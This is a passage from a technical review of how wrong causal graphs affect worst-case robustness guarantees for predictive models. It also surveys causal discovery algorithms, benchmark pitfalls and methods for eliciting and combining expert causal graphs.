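As noted earlier, even a correct graph may not determine the worst case when there is a hidden common cause. A model class that Christiansen and colleagues use to prove this includes the following example, where A and the N terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

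H = σN_H

X = A + N_X + H/σ

Y = X + N_Y + H/σ

H/σ is N_H, so σ has no effect on the training data. Regressing Y on X gives a coefficient of 4/3. In a new environment that sets X equal to H, the regression's mean squared error is 1.4 if σ = 1, 6.4 if σ = 10 and about 1,046 if σ = 100. The causal coefficient, 1, gives an error of 2 in all three cases. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) proposes much the same remedy as Jalaldoust and colleagues: judging a model by the highest risk consistent with the training data. Judging models this way drastically changes the ranking of robustness methods.

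### Four kinds of mistake

A wrong graph voids the guarantee if the model's actual loss can exceed the worst-case loss that the developer computed. Four kinds of mistake can cause this:

| Mistake | Example | Computed worst-case error | Actual worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed arrow | Y causes X, but the developer assumes X → Y | 0.20 | 1 |
| Omitted hidden common cause | A hidden coin sets both X and Y, but the developer assumes X → Y | 0 | 1 |
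| Missing arrow | Some hospitals test patients according to disease, but the graph has no arrow from disease to test order | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Mutable mechanism left unmarked | Hospitals differ in their ordering policies, but the developer marks only prevalence as mutable | 0.27 | 1 |

The first two rows use the rule Y = X, and the last uses "sick if and only if tested" from the laboratory example. The third row changes that example so that the training hospital tests half its patients at random. The test order is then independent of the disease, so the data fit a graph with no arrow between them. The model predicts disease when the recorded result is above 0. Without the arrow, the worst hospital in the set tests nobody, and the model misses every sick patient. With the arrow, the set also includes a hospital that tests only healthy patients, where the model still misses every sick patient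 and also gives false alarms for 31% of the healthy ones.

Data can reveal other missing arrows. Suppose half the training patients are old, and 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones have a disease. A developer marks the age distribution as mutable but draws no arrow from age to disease. A model that always predicts "healthy" then appears to have a 20% error under any age distribution, although its error is 30% in a hospital with only old patients. The training data contradict this graph, because age and disease are correlated.

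*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) notes that an unmarked mechanism also amounts to a missing arrow, the arrow from a selection node.

### Why extra arrows and marks are safe

Unnecessary arrows and marks don't void the guarantee, as long as the arrows follow the causal order. The proof is short when all variables are recorded. Let G be a graph that the training distribution P satisfies, meaning P is the product of the factors P(v_i | pa_i), and let U be the uncertainty set for G and a list of mutable mechanisms.

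If the developer marks one more variable, V_j, its fixed factor P(v_j | pa_j) becomes a free factor Q_j(v_j | pa_j). Since Q_j may equal the original factor, the new set contains every distribution in U.

Now suppose the developer adds an arrow from A to B, where A is not a descendant of B, so the graph still has no cycles. Only the factor for B changes:

- If B is mutable, its factor changes from Q(b | pa_B) to Q(b | pa_B, a). Mechanisms that ignore A are still allowed, so the new set contains all of U and usually more.
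- If B is fixed, its factor changes from P(b | pa_B) to P(b | pa_B, a). Because P satisfies G, B is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. A is one of these non-descendants, so the two factors are equal and the set doesn't change.

Repeating these steps covers any number of extra arrows and marks. A model's worst-case risk over the larger set is at least as high as over U, so it is still an upper bound on the model's risk in every environment in U.

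The proof requires P to satisfy the smaller graph, which it doesn't in the example with age and disease. Without the arrow, age and disease are independent in every distribution in the set, so the set doesn't contain the training distribution. The proof also has a gap when some combination of values of A and B's parents never occurs in training. The data then don't determine P(b | pa_B, a) for that combination, and the two sets are only certain to be nested if the developer uses P(b | pa_B) for the missing values.

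Thams and colleagues use the same argument to let a mutable mechanism depend on variables that did not affect it in training. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that, if there are no hidden common causes, conditioning on extra variables does no harm as long as they come before the mutable variable in the causal order. A developer who doesn't know which facts doctors consider when ordering a test can therefore condition on the patient's age and whole medical history, but not on the test result.

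To cover hidden common causes, Rahman and colleagues use a more general argument based on a known lemma. If one graph contains all the arrows and hidden common causes of another, it can produce every distribution the smaller graph can. Adding a double-headed arrow is therefore safe too, as long as the developer computes the worst case over all causal models that fit the training data.

A reversed arrow doesn't have this protection, because reversing an arrow removes one and adds another. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, compare the two mistakes on a five-variable graph. They count the ordered pairs of variables for which the wrong graph can give a wrong answer about how intervening on one affects the other. The count is 0 out of 20 for an extra arrow and 8 for a reversed one. They prove that all the answers are correct,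 whatever the data-generating distribution, exactly when the assumed graph contains every arrow in the true one. A developer who knows only the causal order can therefore draw every arrow that the order allows.

### What the extra caution costs

Unnecessary arrows and marks lead to a less useful model or a looser bound. If the hospitals in the table do all test at random, the extra arrow from disease to test order needlessly raises the computed worst-case error from 0.50 to 0.65. The developer might then reject the model in favour of a constant prediction, which is less accurate wherever doctors order tests. An unnecessary mark can loosen the bound even more. If X causes Y and the developer marks both mechanisms as mutable, the guaranteed error of the rule Y = X rises from 0.2 to 1. Pearl and Bareinboim note that selection nodes on every variable would prevent any transfer of information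 between populations.

*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* gives an example of looser bounds, though on a causal effect rather than a prediction error. With the true graph, the outermost bounds in this 2026 paper were 0.01 and 0.41. Adding one wrong arrow widened them to −0.23 and 0.59, and adding a second widened them to −0.35 and 0.67. The wider bounds still contained the correct ones, but they no longer showed whether the effect was positive.

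Christiansen and colleagues prove a similar asymmetry for robust training when interventions affect only the features. If the set of interventions used for training includes all those that can occur, the model's worst-case squared error is no higher than the causal function's. The causal function has the same error under every intervention, so a model that matches or beats its worst case over the training interventions also does so over the ones that can occur. If the set omits some possible interventions, the model can do worse than the causal function.

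### Worst cases that could not happen

Thams and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't know the graph can still factorise the training distribution differently, let one factor vary and compute a worst-case loss. But the worst case may then be a change that could not happen. Under their example factorisation, P(Y) · P(O | Y) · P(L, A | O, Y), a new testing policy would change patients' ages.

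For example, suppose half the patients are old, and doctors test 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones, regardless of disease. If a developer uses this factorisation and sets the testing rate to 100%, the computed share of old patients rises from 50% to 80%. A model that is wrong about 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones, tested or not, then appears to have a worst-case error of 26%. Its real error is 20% under every testing policy.

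The computed loss can also be too low. Suppose a model is wrong about every young patient who gets a test and right about everyone else. The non-causal calculation gives a worst-case error of 20%, because only 20% of tested patients in the training data are young. In a hospital that tests everyone, half the patients are still young, so the error is 50%.

### Wrong graphs in experiments

*Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge* (2019) presents a method that uses a causal graph to choose among trained models. The paper tested the effect of wrong graphs on this method, using data simulated from 100 random graphs with 4 to 64 variables. The more arrows the experimenters flipped or added, the worse the chosen models did on perturbed data. The experiment combined the two kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show how much harm the added arrows did on their own.

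*Use What You Know* (2026) studies a neural network that estimates causal effects from data and a partial graph. Reversing some of the graph's arrows quickly made the estimates much worse, while leaving the same arrows unspecified made them worse only gradually.

Some calculations are less sensitive to the graph. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) estimates how image corruptions affect the accuracy of vision models, and mistakes in the graph added less than 1% to the error of its estimates. But these were estimates of average effects, and a small error in an average doesn't limit the error in the worst case. In the two-variable example, a new environment might generate X as before in 99% of cases and reverse it in the rest. This would raise the average error of the rule Y = X only from 0.20 to 0.206, but the worst-case error is 1 if Y causes X.

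## Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery means inferring a causal graph from data. As the previous section showed, data from one environment can't determine the direction of an arrow between two variables when there is no independence to test. With three or more variables, though, most graphs imply some independences, and testing for these can rule out many of the alternatives.

### The PC algorithm

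The PC algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the oldest methods. It assumes that the graph has no cycles, that no two recorded variables have a hidden common cause, and that the data are faithful to the graph. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, demonstrate it on four variables. In a medical version of their example, smoking and asbestos exposure both cause lung disease, lung disease causes a cough, and smokers are no more likely than others to work with asbestos. PC starts with the data alone and proceeds as follows:

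1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, six lines in all.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. Here, the line between smoking and asbestos goes.
3. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent given a third. Among people with the same disease status, neither smoking nor asbestos exposure gives any information about coughing, so two more lines go.
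4. Repeat with larger sets of conditioning variables. In this example there are no further independences, and three lines remain, all of them ending at lung disease.
5. Find the colliders. Smoking and asbestos each have a line to lung disease but not to each other, and they are independent when disease status is unknown. If lung disease caused either of them, they would be associated. Both arrows therefore point at lung disease.
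6. Orient any other line that can only run one way. If coughing caused lung disease, smoking and coughing would be independent when disease status is unknown. They are not, so the arrow runs from disease to cough.

This leaves only the true graph. But if nobody had recorded asbestos exposure, PC would find that smoking and coughing are independent given lung disease. That is true if smoking causes disease and disease causes coughing, if coughing causes disease and disease causes smoking, or if disease causes both. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, so PC leaves both lines without arrowheads.

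The 25 possible graphs on three variables form 11 equivalence classes. Only four graphs are alone in their class: the graph with no arrows and the three in which two unconnected variables cause the third. For the other 21, PC cannot determine the direction of at least one arrow, even with unlimited data. A developer can then choose among the remaining graphs using outside knowledge, or look for a predictor that works under all of them.

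### What FCI adds

The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm allows for hidden common causes. Suppose a seaside town records the price of ice cream, ice cream sales, drownings and the number of lifeguards, but not the temperature. The price affects sales, lifeguards affect drownings, and hot weather increases both sales and drownings.

The price is independent of drownings, so sales must be a collider between them. This puts an arrowhead at the sales end of the line between sales and drownings. The number of lifeguards is independent of sales, so the same reasoning puts an arrowhead at the drownings end. PC doesn't allow a line with two arrowheads, so the result is an orientation conflict. In FCI, such a line represents a hidden common cause.

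FCI marks the price end of the line between price and sales with a circle, because the independences among these variables don't determine whether the price affects sales or the two share another hidden cause. In other cases, FCI can rule out a hidden common cause. In the smoking example, if lung disease and coughing had a hidden common cause, smoking and coughing would be dependent given disease status, and they are not.

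### Scores and functional forms

Other algorithms search for the graph that fits the data best. Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, starts with no arrows and keeps adding the one that most improves a score, usually a measure of fit minus a penalty for complexity. It then removes arrows as long as this improves the score. With unlimited data and much the same assumptions, GES finds the same equivalence class as PC.

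The number of candidates makes an exhaustive search impossible for all but the smallest problems. *Algorithms for Causal Discovery* (2017) lists the counts: 25 graphs on three variables, 543 on four, and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. According to *Structure Learning* (2022), there are about 2.4 × 10⁷² on twenty. NOTEARS, a widely used newer method, avoids stepping from graph to graph. It puts the strength of every possible arrow among d variables into a matrix W and adjusts all the entries at once, subject to the constraint

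tr( exp(W ∘ W) ) − d = 0

Here W ∘ W squares each entry of W, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix exponential. Every cycle in the graph adds a positive amount to this sum, so the left side is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles.

A third group of methods can determine the direction of an arrow between just two variables by assuming something about how causes produce effects. LiNGAM assumes linear effects and noise that doesn't follow a normal distribution. For example, let X and N be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + N. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of ½ and a residual that depends on Y, since it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2 but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. Only the true direction leaves an independent residual. LiNGAM needs the noise to be non-normal because if X and N were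 both normal, the residual would be independent in both directions.

Related methods allow nonlinear effects with additive noise, and even allow the measuring instrument to distort the result. Glymour and colleagues argue that exactly normal variables are rare in linear systems, because a sum of independent terms is exactly normal only if every term is. They concede that the causal direction is harder to identify the closer the variables are to normal, and say it is generally hard to recover for variables with only a few possible values, such as whether a doctor ordered a test.

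| Method | What it assumes besides the absence of cycles | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Faithfulness, no hidden common causes | Equivalence class |
| FCI | Faithfulness | Equivalence class that allows hidden common causes |
| GES | Much the same as PC, and a suitable score | Equivalence class |
| LiNGAM | Linear effects, non-normal noise, no hidden common causes | A single graph |

### Data from several environments

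A second environment can also reveal the direction of an arrow. In the previous section's example, Y equals X in 80% of cases, and the worst-case error of the rule Y = X is 0.2 if X causes Y but 1 if Y causes X. Suppose a second hospital has X = 1 in 80% of its cases instead of 50%, and Y still equals X in 80% of cases for each value of X. Among cases with Y = 1, the share with X = 1 is then 94% instead of 80%, and among cases with Y = 0 it is 50% instead of 20%.

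When P(X) changes between environments but P(Y | X) does not, the direction of causation determines which mechanisms have changed. If X causes Y, only the mechanism of X has changed. If Y causes X, both mechanisms have changed in ways that happen to leave P(Y | X) unchanged. The faithfulness assumption rules out this coincidence.

PC can draw this conclusion if the developer pools the data and adds a variable H for the hospital, on the assumption that X and Y don't affect which hospital a patient goes to. The result depends on what differs between the hospitals:

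| What differs, if X causes Y | Independence in the pooled data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism of X | H and Y, given X | H → X → Y |
| Mechanism of Y | H and X | H → Y ← X |
| Both mechanisms | None | Direction remains open |
| Neither mechanism | H and the pair (X, Y) | Direction remains open |

The arrows from H act as selection nodes, so the developer learns both the causal direction and which mechanism changed. For example, if two hospitals have equally many sick patients but different testing policies, PC finds H → O ← Y. This shows that disease affects the test order and that the ordering policy is mutable.

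A hidden common cause can make an unchanged mechanism look different. Rahman and colleagues measured this in 52 tests on a laboratory device called a light tunnel, which has 38 variables and a known causal graph. When the data included the component that had changed, the best method had a recovery rate of 100%. When the researchers hid that component, the methods had to identify all the variables it directly affected, and the same method's rate fell to 50%. The researchers' own method reached 87%, but only 63% when there were several variables to find.

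No method can detect a change that hasn't happened yet. If two hospitals have the same testing policy, PC finds no arrow from H to the test order, whether the policy is fixed or will change next month. Sampling more hospitals helps, but even if 26% of all hospitals had a different policy, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time. A new national guideline could also change the policy everywhere at once, which can't be predicted from a sample of today's hospitals. The developer therefore still has to decide which mechanisms to mark as mutable, and can use the data to add marks but not to remove them.

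### When effects cancel

Faithfulness fails when a variable affects another along two paths and the effects cancel. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, give this example, in which all the noise terms are independent with variance 1:

Z = X + N_Z

W = Z + N_W

Y = 2X − 2W + N_Y

Raising X by one unit raises Y by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through Z and W. X and Y are therefore independent, so PC removes the line between them and returns the chain X − Z − W − Y. If Z stops responding to X in a new environment, Y will rise by 2 for each unit increase in X, but the learned graph implies that the two will be unrelated.

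Exact cancellation is unlikely if the strengths of the effects are unrelated to one another, but control systems are designed to produce it. A good thermostat, for example, makes the indoor temperature almost independent of the outdoor temperature. Near-cancellation also makes an association hard to detect. If the direct effect in the example were 2.05 instead of 2, a standard test would need about 28,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the association between X and Y.

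The laboratory example violates faithfulness because of how blank entries were filled in, not because of anything unusual about the hospital. The record holds L = 0 for every untested patient, so L alone determines whether a doctor ordered the test. Given L, the test order can't vary, so it is independent of the disease. PC therefore removes the line between disease and test order, however much data it has. This is the same missing arrow that voided the guarantee in the previous section.

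### How much data is enough

Glymour and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on independences generally have only "pointwise" consistency. For any one faithful distribution, the chance of a wrong answer goes to zero as the data grow, but no single sample size keeps that chance low for all of them. Stronger guarantees exist for sparse graphs, under assumptions stronger than faithfulness.

Weak effects can lead PC to the wrong graph. Faltenbacher and colleagues consider a chain X → Y → Z in which each effect has strength 0.2 and each noise term has variance 1. The effect of X on Z is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so a test can easily miss it. PC then removes the line between X and Z without conditioning on Y, so it concludes that Y is a collider and returns X → Y ← Z. This reverses the arrow between Y and Z, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake for an uncertainty set.

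This happens when there are enough cases to detect the direct effects but too few to detect the indirect one. The table gives the approximate number of cases that a standard test at the 5% level needs for an 80% chance of detecting each association:

| Strength of each effect | Cases needed for X and Y | Cases needed for X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 55 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 5,100 |
| 0.1 | 790 | 79,000 |

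With effects of 0.1, PC will usually reverse the arrow in a data set of 10,000 cases, which most developers would consider large.

*On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery* (Wadhwa and Dong, 2021) obtains a guarantee by assuming that every dependence is either absent or stronger than a known minimum. Halving this minimum quadruples the number of cases that the bound requires, at least when the conditioning variables have few possible values. The guarantee also requires every independence test to be correct. With ten variables, there are 45 pairs and 256 possible conditioning sets for each, so the algorithm may need up to 11,520 tests. If experts know that no pair needs more than one conditioning variable, the maximum falls to 405.

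PC treats a failure to find dependence as proof of independence, so it tends to leave out arrows when data are scarce. Extra arrows would be the safer mistake, and a developer can make PC keep more lines by using a less strict test for dependence. But PC infers directions from the lines it removes, so a graph with more lines usually has fewer arrowheads.

### Checking the result without the true graph

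*Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that a single wrong test can affect the whole graph. Orientation conflicts are one sign of a problem, but software often resolves them automatically, for example by keeping the first direction it found, so the user never sees them.

Faltenbacher and colleagues propose checking the graph PC returns against every independence test it ran. In the example with cancelling effects, X and Y tested as independent, but the graph connects them through Z and W, so an assumption or a test was wrong. On a standard data set of 392 cars, PC reported no conflicts, yet about 8% of its test results contradicted its graph. In simulations with 10,400 random graphs, PC's graph was more accurate on average when a smaller share of the test results contradicted it.

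The check can't catch every error. In the chain with weak effects, the reversed arrow agrees with every test PC normally runs. Faltenbacher and colleagues prove that no check limited to the same test results and the final graph can detect more errors than theirs. In the chain, one more test, of X and Z given Y, could reveal the mistake, but in other cases even extra tests don't help.

### Simulated benchmarks that give away the answer

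Researchers usually evaluate discovery methods on simulated data because they know the true graph. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that many such simulations accidentally reveal the causal order through the variables' variances. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, so variance accumulates from cause to effect. For example, if B = A + N, where A and N are independent and each has variance 1, then B has variance 2.

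In linear simulations with common settings for the weights and noise, variance increased along more than 94% of the causal paths on average. A deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it matched the leading methods, including NOTEARS. When every variable was rescaled to have the same variance, NOTEARS and a similar method no longer recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class.

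In real data, variance doesn't reliably indicate causal order, because it depends on the choice of units. If A is a length in metres, converting it to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and puts it after B in an ordering by variance. Rescaling simulated data doesn't fully solve the problem, since it leaves patterns in the correlations that a method could still exploit.

*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) later used simulations to test 12 algorithms when their assumptions are false. Its more than 70,000 experiments covered eight kinds of violation, such as hidden common causes, measurement error and missing data. In theory, none of the algorithms allows for hidden common causes or measurement error, but methods like NOTEARS, which adjust all arrows at once, held up well in every scenario except the one with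 rescaled variables. This exception makes the other results less reassuring, because the methods may have owed some of their robustness to the variances. The basic linear simulation used the same range of weights that Reisach and colleagues had criticised.

In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on data recorded over time, running about 30 million trials under 33 kinds of violation, each at several levels of severity. Different methods were robust to different violations, so it is hard for a developer who doesn't know which violations are present to choose one. They also found that combining several methods can make the results more robust.

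### Physical systems with a known graph

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two devices that supply real data with a known causal graph. One, the light tunnel that Rahman and colleagues later used, contains a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and several light sensors. The other is a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors. Gamella and colleagues worked out the graphs from physics and checked them with randomised experiments.

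GES received 10,000 observations from the light tunnel. A second method, UT-IGSP, also received 1,000 observations from each of several experiments that changed one of the variables, but no information about which variable was changed. Both methods recovered the strong, linear effects of the light source on the sensors. Both had difficulty recovering the nonlinear effects of the polariser angles and the weak effects of some small additional lights. This would be expected, since both relied on linear models with normal noise. The researchers reported UT-IGSP's result for the settings that agreed best with the true graph, which favoured the method.

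A model that predicts a sensor reading can fail badly if it relies on a graph that omits the arrow from a polariser's angle to that reading. The angles of the two polarisers together determine how much light gets through, so turning one can darken the sensor behind it even if the light source stays the same.

PCMCI+, a time-series version of PC, did about as well as random guessing on data from the wind tunnel, although the data matched the setting it was designed for. Faltenbacher and colleagues point out that the researchers discarded every line with an orientation conflict, which may explain part of the poor result. Gamella and colleagues describe their tests as illustrations rather than a full benchmark, and caution that methods that succeed on such simple devices may still fail on larger systems.

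### A test on company accounts

Most practical data are messier than readings from a light tunnel. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) followed 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters. They recorded 71 types of corporate action, such as personnel changes, and 11 items from financial statements, such as revenue. Three annotators judged, without seeing the data, which actions directly affect which items. They labelled 222 pairs as direct and 429 as not direct, and left out 130 uncertain ones.

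Each discovery method ranked the pairs. Its score is the probability that it ranks a direct pair above a pair that is not direct, for the same action, so random guessing gets 0.5. The six methods in the main results scored between 0.528 and 0.700. Simple cross-correlation, which measures how strongly an action correlates with later values of an item, scored 0.824. The researchers used the annotators' labels to choose the best configuration of every method, including cross-correlation, so all these scores are upper limits.

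But cross-correlation's lead is partly an artefact. Some items, such as cash flow or equity, may have more direct causes than others. A rule that ignored the company data and scored each item by how often the annotators had linked it to other actions reached 0.860. The researchers removed this advantage by comparing actions for the same item. Cross-correlation then scored 0.643 and the best discovery method 0.579, with overlapping margins of error. Discovery methods therefore did no better than cross-correlation, but may not have done much worse.

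One reason is that many actions were rare. The researchers planted artificial effects of a tenth of a standard deviation in the data and found that an action had to occur about 752 times for an 80% chance of detecting its effect. Of the 71 actions, 40 occurred less often than that. Actions also tended to coincide, which makes their effects hard to separate. A typical action occurred in the same quarter as another action by the same company 89% of the time.

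The researchers then made the task easier by supplying the annotators' graph. If the graph is correct and complete, an action that doesn't directly affect an item should be independent of it given the item's direct causes. For items such as income and cash flow, conditioning on these causes should have separated the pairs with a direct effect from the rest. Instead, it lowered the score of a simple regression test from 0.647 to 0.533. Across versions of this test, 64% to 83% of the associations that should have disappeared remained.

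Hidden common causes could explain this, but so could mistakes in the graph. The annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs, and nobody confirmed their judgements by experiment. The study therefore supports the claim that such data are hard to learn from more strongly than the claim that any particular method gave wrong answers.

### Where discovery has worked

Supporters of causal discovery point to cases with better data or easier questions. Glymour and colleagues discuss a well-known data set of protein concentrations in cells under various chemical treatments. Earlier reanalyses had generally failed to reproduce the graph that experts had drawn up. Using the knowledge that the proteins don't affect which treatment a cell receives, an algorithm called FASK came close to an extended version of that graph, though it missed one well-established arrow. The choice of method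 also matters, since Faltenbacher and colleagues got orientation conflicts when they ran PC on the same data.

In another example, researchers looked for genes that influence when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers. They had measurements of 21,326 genes but only 47 samples, far too few to learn a complete graph. They ran PC on 100 random halves of the data and, for each half, calculated the smallest effect each gene could have under any graph in the resulting equivalence class. They then ranked the genes by how often this smallest effect was among the largest. Five of the top 25 genes were already known to affect flowering time. The researchers could test nine of the others with mutant plants, and four of those also affected it.

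Four out of nine is a good result for a search through 21,000 genes, although Glymour and colleagues don't report how often randomly chosen genes would pass the same test. The question was also easier than the one a developer faces, because a wrong gene on the list wastes only one experiment and a missing gene does no harm to the others. An uncertainty set depends on the arrows that the graph leaves out, and a list of likely causes gives no assurance that leaving them out is correct.

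Experiments can provide some of that assurance. In the laboratory example, 73% of tested patients are sick, which could mean that disease affects testing, that testing affects disease, or that the two have a hidden common cause. If a hospital ordered tests at random for a month and the share fell to 50%, this would rule out an overall effect of testing on disease. A developer still unsure which of the other two explanations was right would have to allow for both, because the experiment wouldn't distinguish between them.

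## Getting the graph from experts and language models

A doctor can tell without any data that a disease affects which tests colleagues order, and that a test result can't affect the decision to order the same test. Developers can therefore ask experts about the parts of a graph that the data leave open. An uncertainty set requires answers to four separate questions:

| Question | Example | Consequence of a wrong answer |
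|---|---|---|
| Which arrows exist? | Does the disease affect the test order? | An unnecessary arrow makes the model too cautious |
| Which arrows can the developer rule out? | Does age have no direct effect on the result? | A missing arrow can void the guarantee |
| Which mechanisms may change? | Do hospitals order tests differently? | A missing mark can void the guarantee |
| By how much? | What is the lowest share of sick patients that any hospital tests? | The actual loss can exceed the computed worst case |

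Different people may know the answers to these questions. A laboratory scientist knows how the result depends on the disease, while a hospital manager may know more about how ordering policies vary. Most of the research below deals only with the first two.

### An elicitation procedure

A procedure that covers all four questions could run as follows:

1. List the variables, including unrecorded ones, such as frailty, that may affect several others.
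2. Put them in causal order, using the timing of events where possible.
3. Draw every arrow that the order allows. For each one, ask whether the earlier variable could affect the later one if all the other listed variables stayed the same. Accept "yes", "no" and "don't know", and remove the arrow only if the answer is "no" and the expert can give a reason.
4. Ask whether anything unrecorded could affect both variables in a pair, and draw a double-headed arrow unless the expert can rule this out.
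5. For each variable, ask whether its mechanism could differ in a new environment, and over what range.
6. Put the same questions to a second expert separately, then compare the answers and record how any disagreements were resolved.

Step 3 takes up to 28 questions with eight variables and up to 1,891 with 62, so it helps to ask the most informative questions first. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) starts with many candidate graphs, weighted by how well they fit the data. For one pair of variables at a time, the expert chooses between an arrow in either direction and no arrow, and each answer changes the weights. Suppose two equally likely graphs differ only in whether disease affects the test order, and an expert would report this arrow with probability 0.8 if it exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the expert reports it, the probability of the graph with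 the arrow rises from 50% to 89%.

This method picks the next question whose answer should reveal the most about the graph. Even a hard question reveals nothing if every candidate graph predicts the same answer. In tests on simulated graphs, the method converged on the true graph faster than asking random questions. But it treats each answer as separate evidence, so if one misconception leads an expert to give five wrong answers, the method counts them as five independent pieces of evidence.

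Researchers can build a graph from published studies instead of asking an expert. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* describes a protocol in which reviewers draw a graph of each study's conclusions, assess whether each arrow is causal, and combine the arrows into one graph. They log their decisions so that others can check why an arrow is there.

### Where experts go wrong

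Most doctors would agree that smoking causes respiratory disease, but whether the graph needs an arrow between the two depends on what other variables it contains. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Order* that if smoking causes the disease only by damaging the lungs, and lung damage is one of the variables, there should be no direct arrow. In *Discussion of Anne's OCIS Talk* (2025), the statistician Vanessa Didelez says that, in her experience, experts often know that A causes Z but not whether the effect is direct, and that the studies they rely on may have used different variables. Mistakenly adding a direct arrow is fairly harmless for an uncertainty set, because the arrow still agrees with the causal order.

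Confusing correlation with cause can do more damage. In the earlier aspirin example, a doctor might notice that patients who take aspirin get lung cancer more often, and draw an arrow from aspirin to cancer. The arrow is unnecessary but harmless if the records include smoking. If they don't, it takes the place of a hidden common cause, and the developer will wrongly expect the link between aspirin and cancer to stay the same when prescribing changes.

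Didelez also warns that people overlook missing variables and missing arrows. Having no arrow between two variables means that neither directly affects the other, but the expert may not have thought about that pair. Step 3 therefore starts with every possible arrow. Some experts will then be reluctant to remove arrows, which makes the model more cautious.

Choosing the variables is difficult too. From their experience with users of their causal analysis software, Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) report in *DoWhy* that domain experts often had trouble deciding which factors belonged in the graph and how finely to divide them. Some didn't understand the system well enough to draw a graph at all. Sharma and colleagues suggest asking experts for less, such as a list of effects they can rule out, or a graph of only the variables that matter for the question.

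### How far experts agree

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, asked two domain experts to independently list the direct causes of a lending decision and label each arrow as an acceptable or unacceptable influence. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.81 for the arrows and 0.74 for the labels. For example, two people who judge ten possible arrows, accept about half and disagree about one would have an alpha of 0.81.

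The experts agreed well, but they only had to find the causes of one variable. The annotators of company accounts, described in the previous section, had a larger task, and they were unanimous about fewer than half of the effects they labelled as direct.

In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants to read descriptions of the eight variables in the Asia graph, a standard test case, and judge how the variables affect one another. The variables include smoking, tuberculosis and lung cancer. The participants largely agreed on some pairs and disagreed widely on others. Some were highly confident about nearly everything, while others gave much more varied answers.

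Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because experts with similar training may overlook the same arrow. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated loan applicants in a system that discriminated directly against women, and measured how many decisions would change if the applicant's gender changed but only the unacceptable influences responded. With the correct graph, the figure was 43%. Without the arrow from gender to the decision, it fell to 1.2%, so the audit missed the discrimination. Adding an unnecessary arrow instead barely changed the figure, which was 44.5%.

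### Expert graphs and algorithmic graphs

*Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023) compares causal graphs from experts with graphs from an algorithm, using a study that followed a group of Danish men from 1953 to 2017. Two experts drew their graphs from theory and earlier research. The algorithm, a version of PC that uses the timing of events, learned its graphs from the study's data. It found only some of the experts' arrows, and did best on the direct effects that the experts were most confident about. It also proposed arrows that the experts had left out, and most of these seemed plausible on later inspection.

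This suggests that an algorithm can remind experts of arrows they overlooked. It is weaker evidence that the new arrows are real, since people can often think of an explanation for an arrow once they see it. Nobody knew the true graph, so where the experts and the algorithm disagreed, either could have been wrong.

The comparison also depends on the choice of algorithm. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* ran 20 algorithms on 1,808 records and compared the results with a graph based on existing knowledge. The algorithms disagreed substantially. The combined graph had 75 arrows among 62 variables, although each arrow needed support from only four algorithms.

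### Why a majority vote can fail

A developer with several expert graphs needs a way to combine them. Taking a vote on each arrow seems natural, but Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, show that the result may not be a valid causal graph. In their example, an aid agency consults three experts about famine:

- Expert 1: crop yields → famine → political conflict
- Expert 2: famine → political conflict → crop yields
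- Expert 3: political conflict → crop yields → famine

Each of the three arrows gets two votes, so the majority's graph runs in a circle. They then prove that, with three or more variables, no rule for combining graphs can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of graphs without cycles.
- The combined graph never has a cycle.
- The decision on each arrow depends only on the experts' views about that arrow, and the rule treats "yes" and "no" alike.
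- The rule doesn't always copy the same expert.

Giving up one condition makes a usable rule possible. For example, the developer can keep an arrow only if a large majority of the experts support it. With m variables, requiring support from more than (m − 1)/m of the experts rules out cycles. A cycle has at most m arrows, and fewer than 1/m of the experts would reject each one, so at least one expert would have to accept them all. That is impossible if, as assumed, no expert's graph has a cycle. But with 20 experts and eight variables, an arrow would need 18 votes, and many real arrows would probably fall short.

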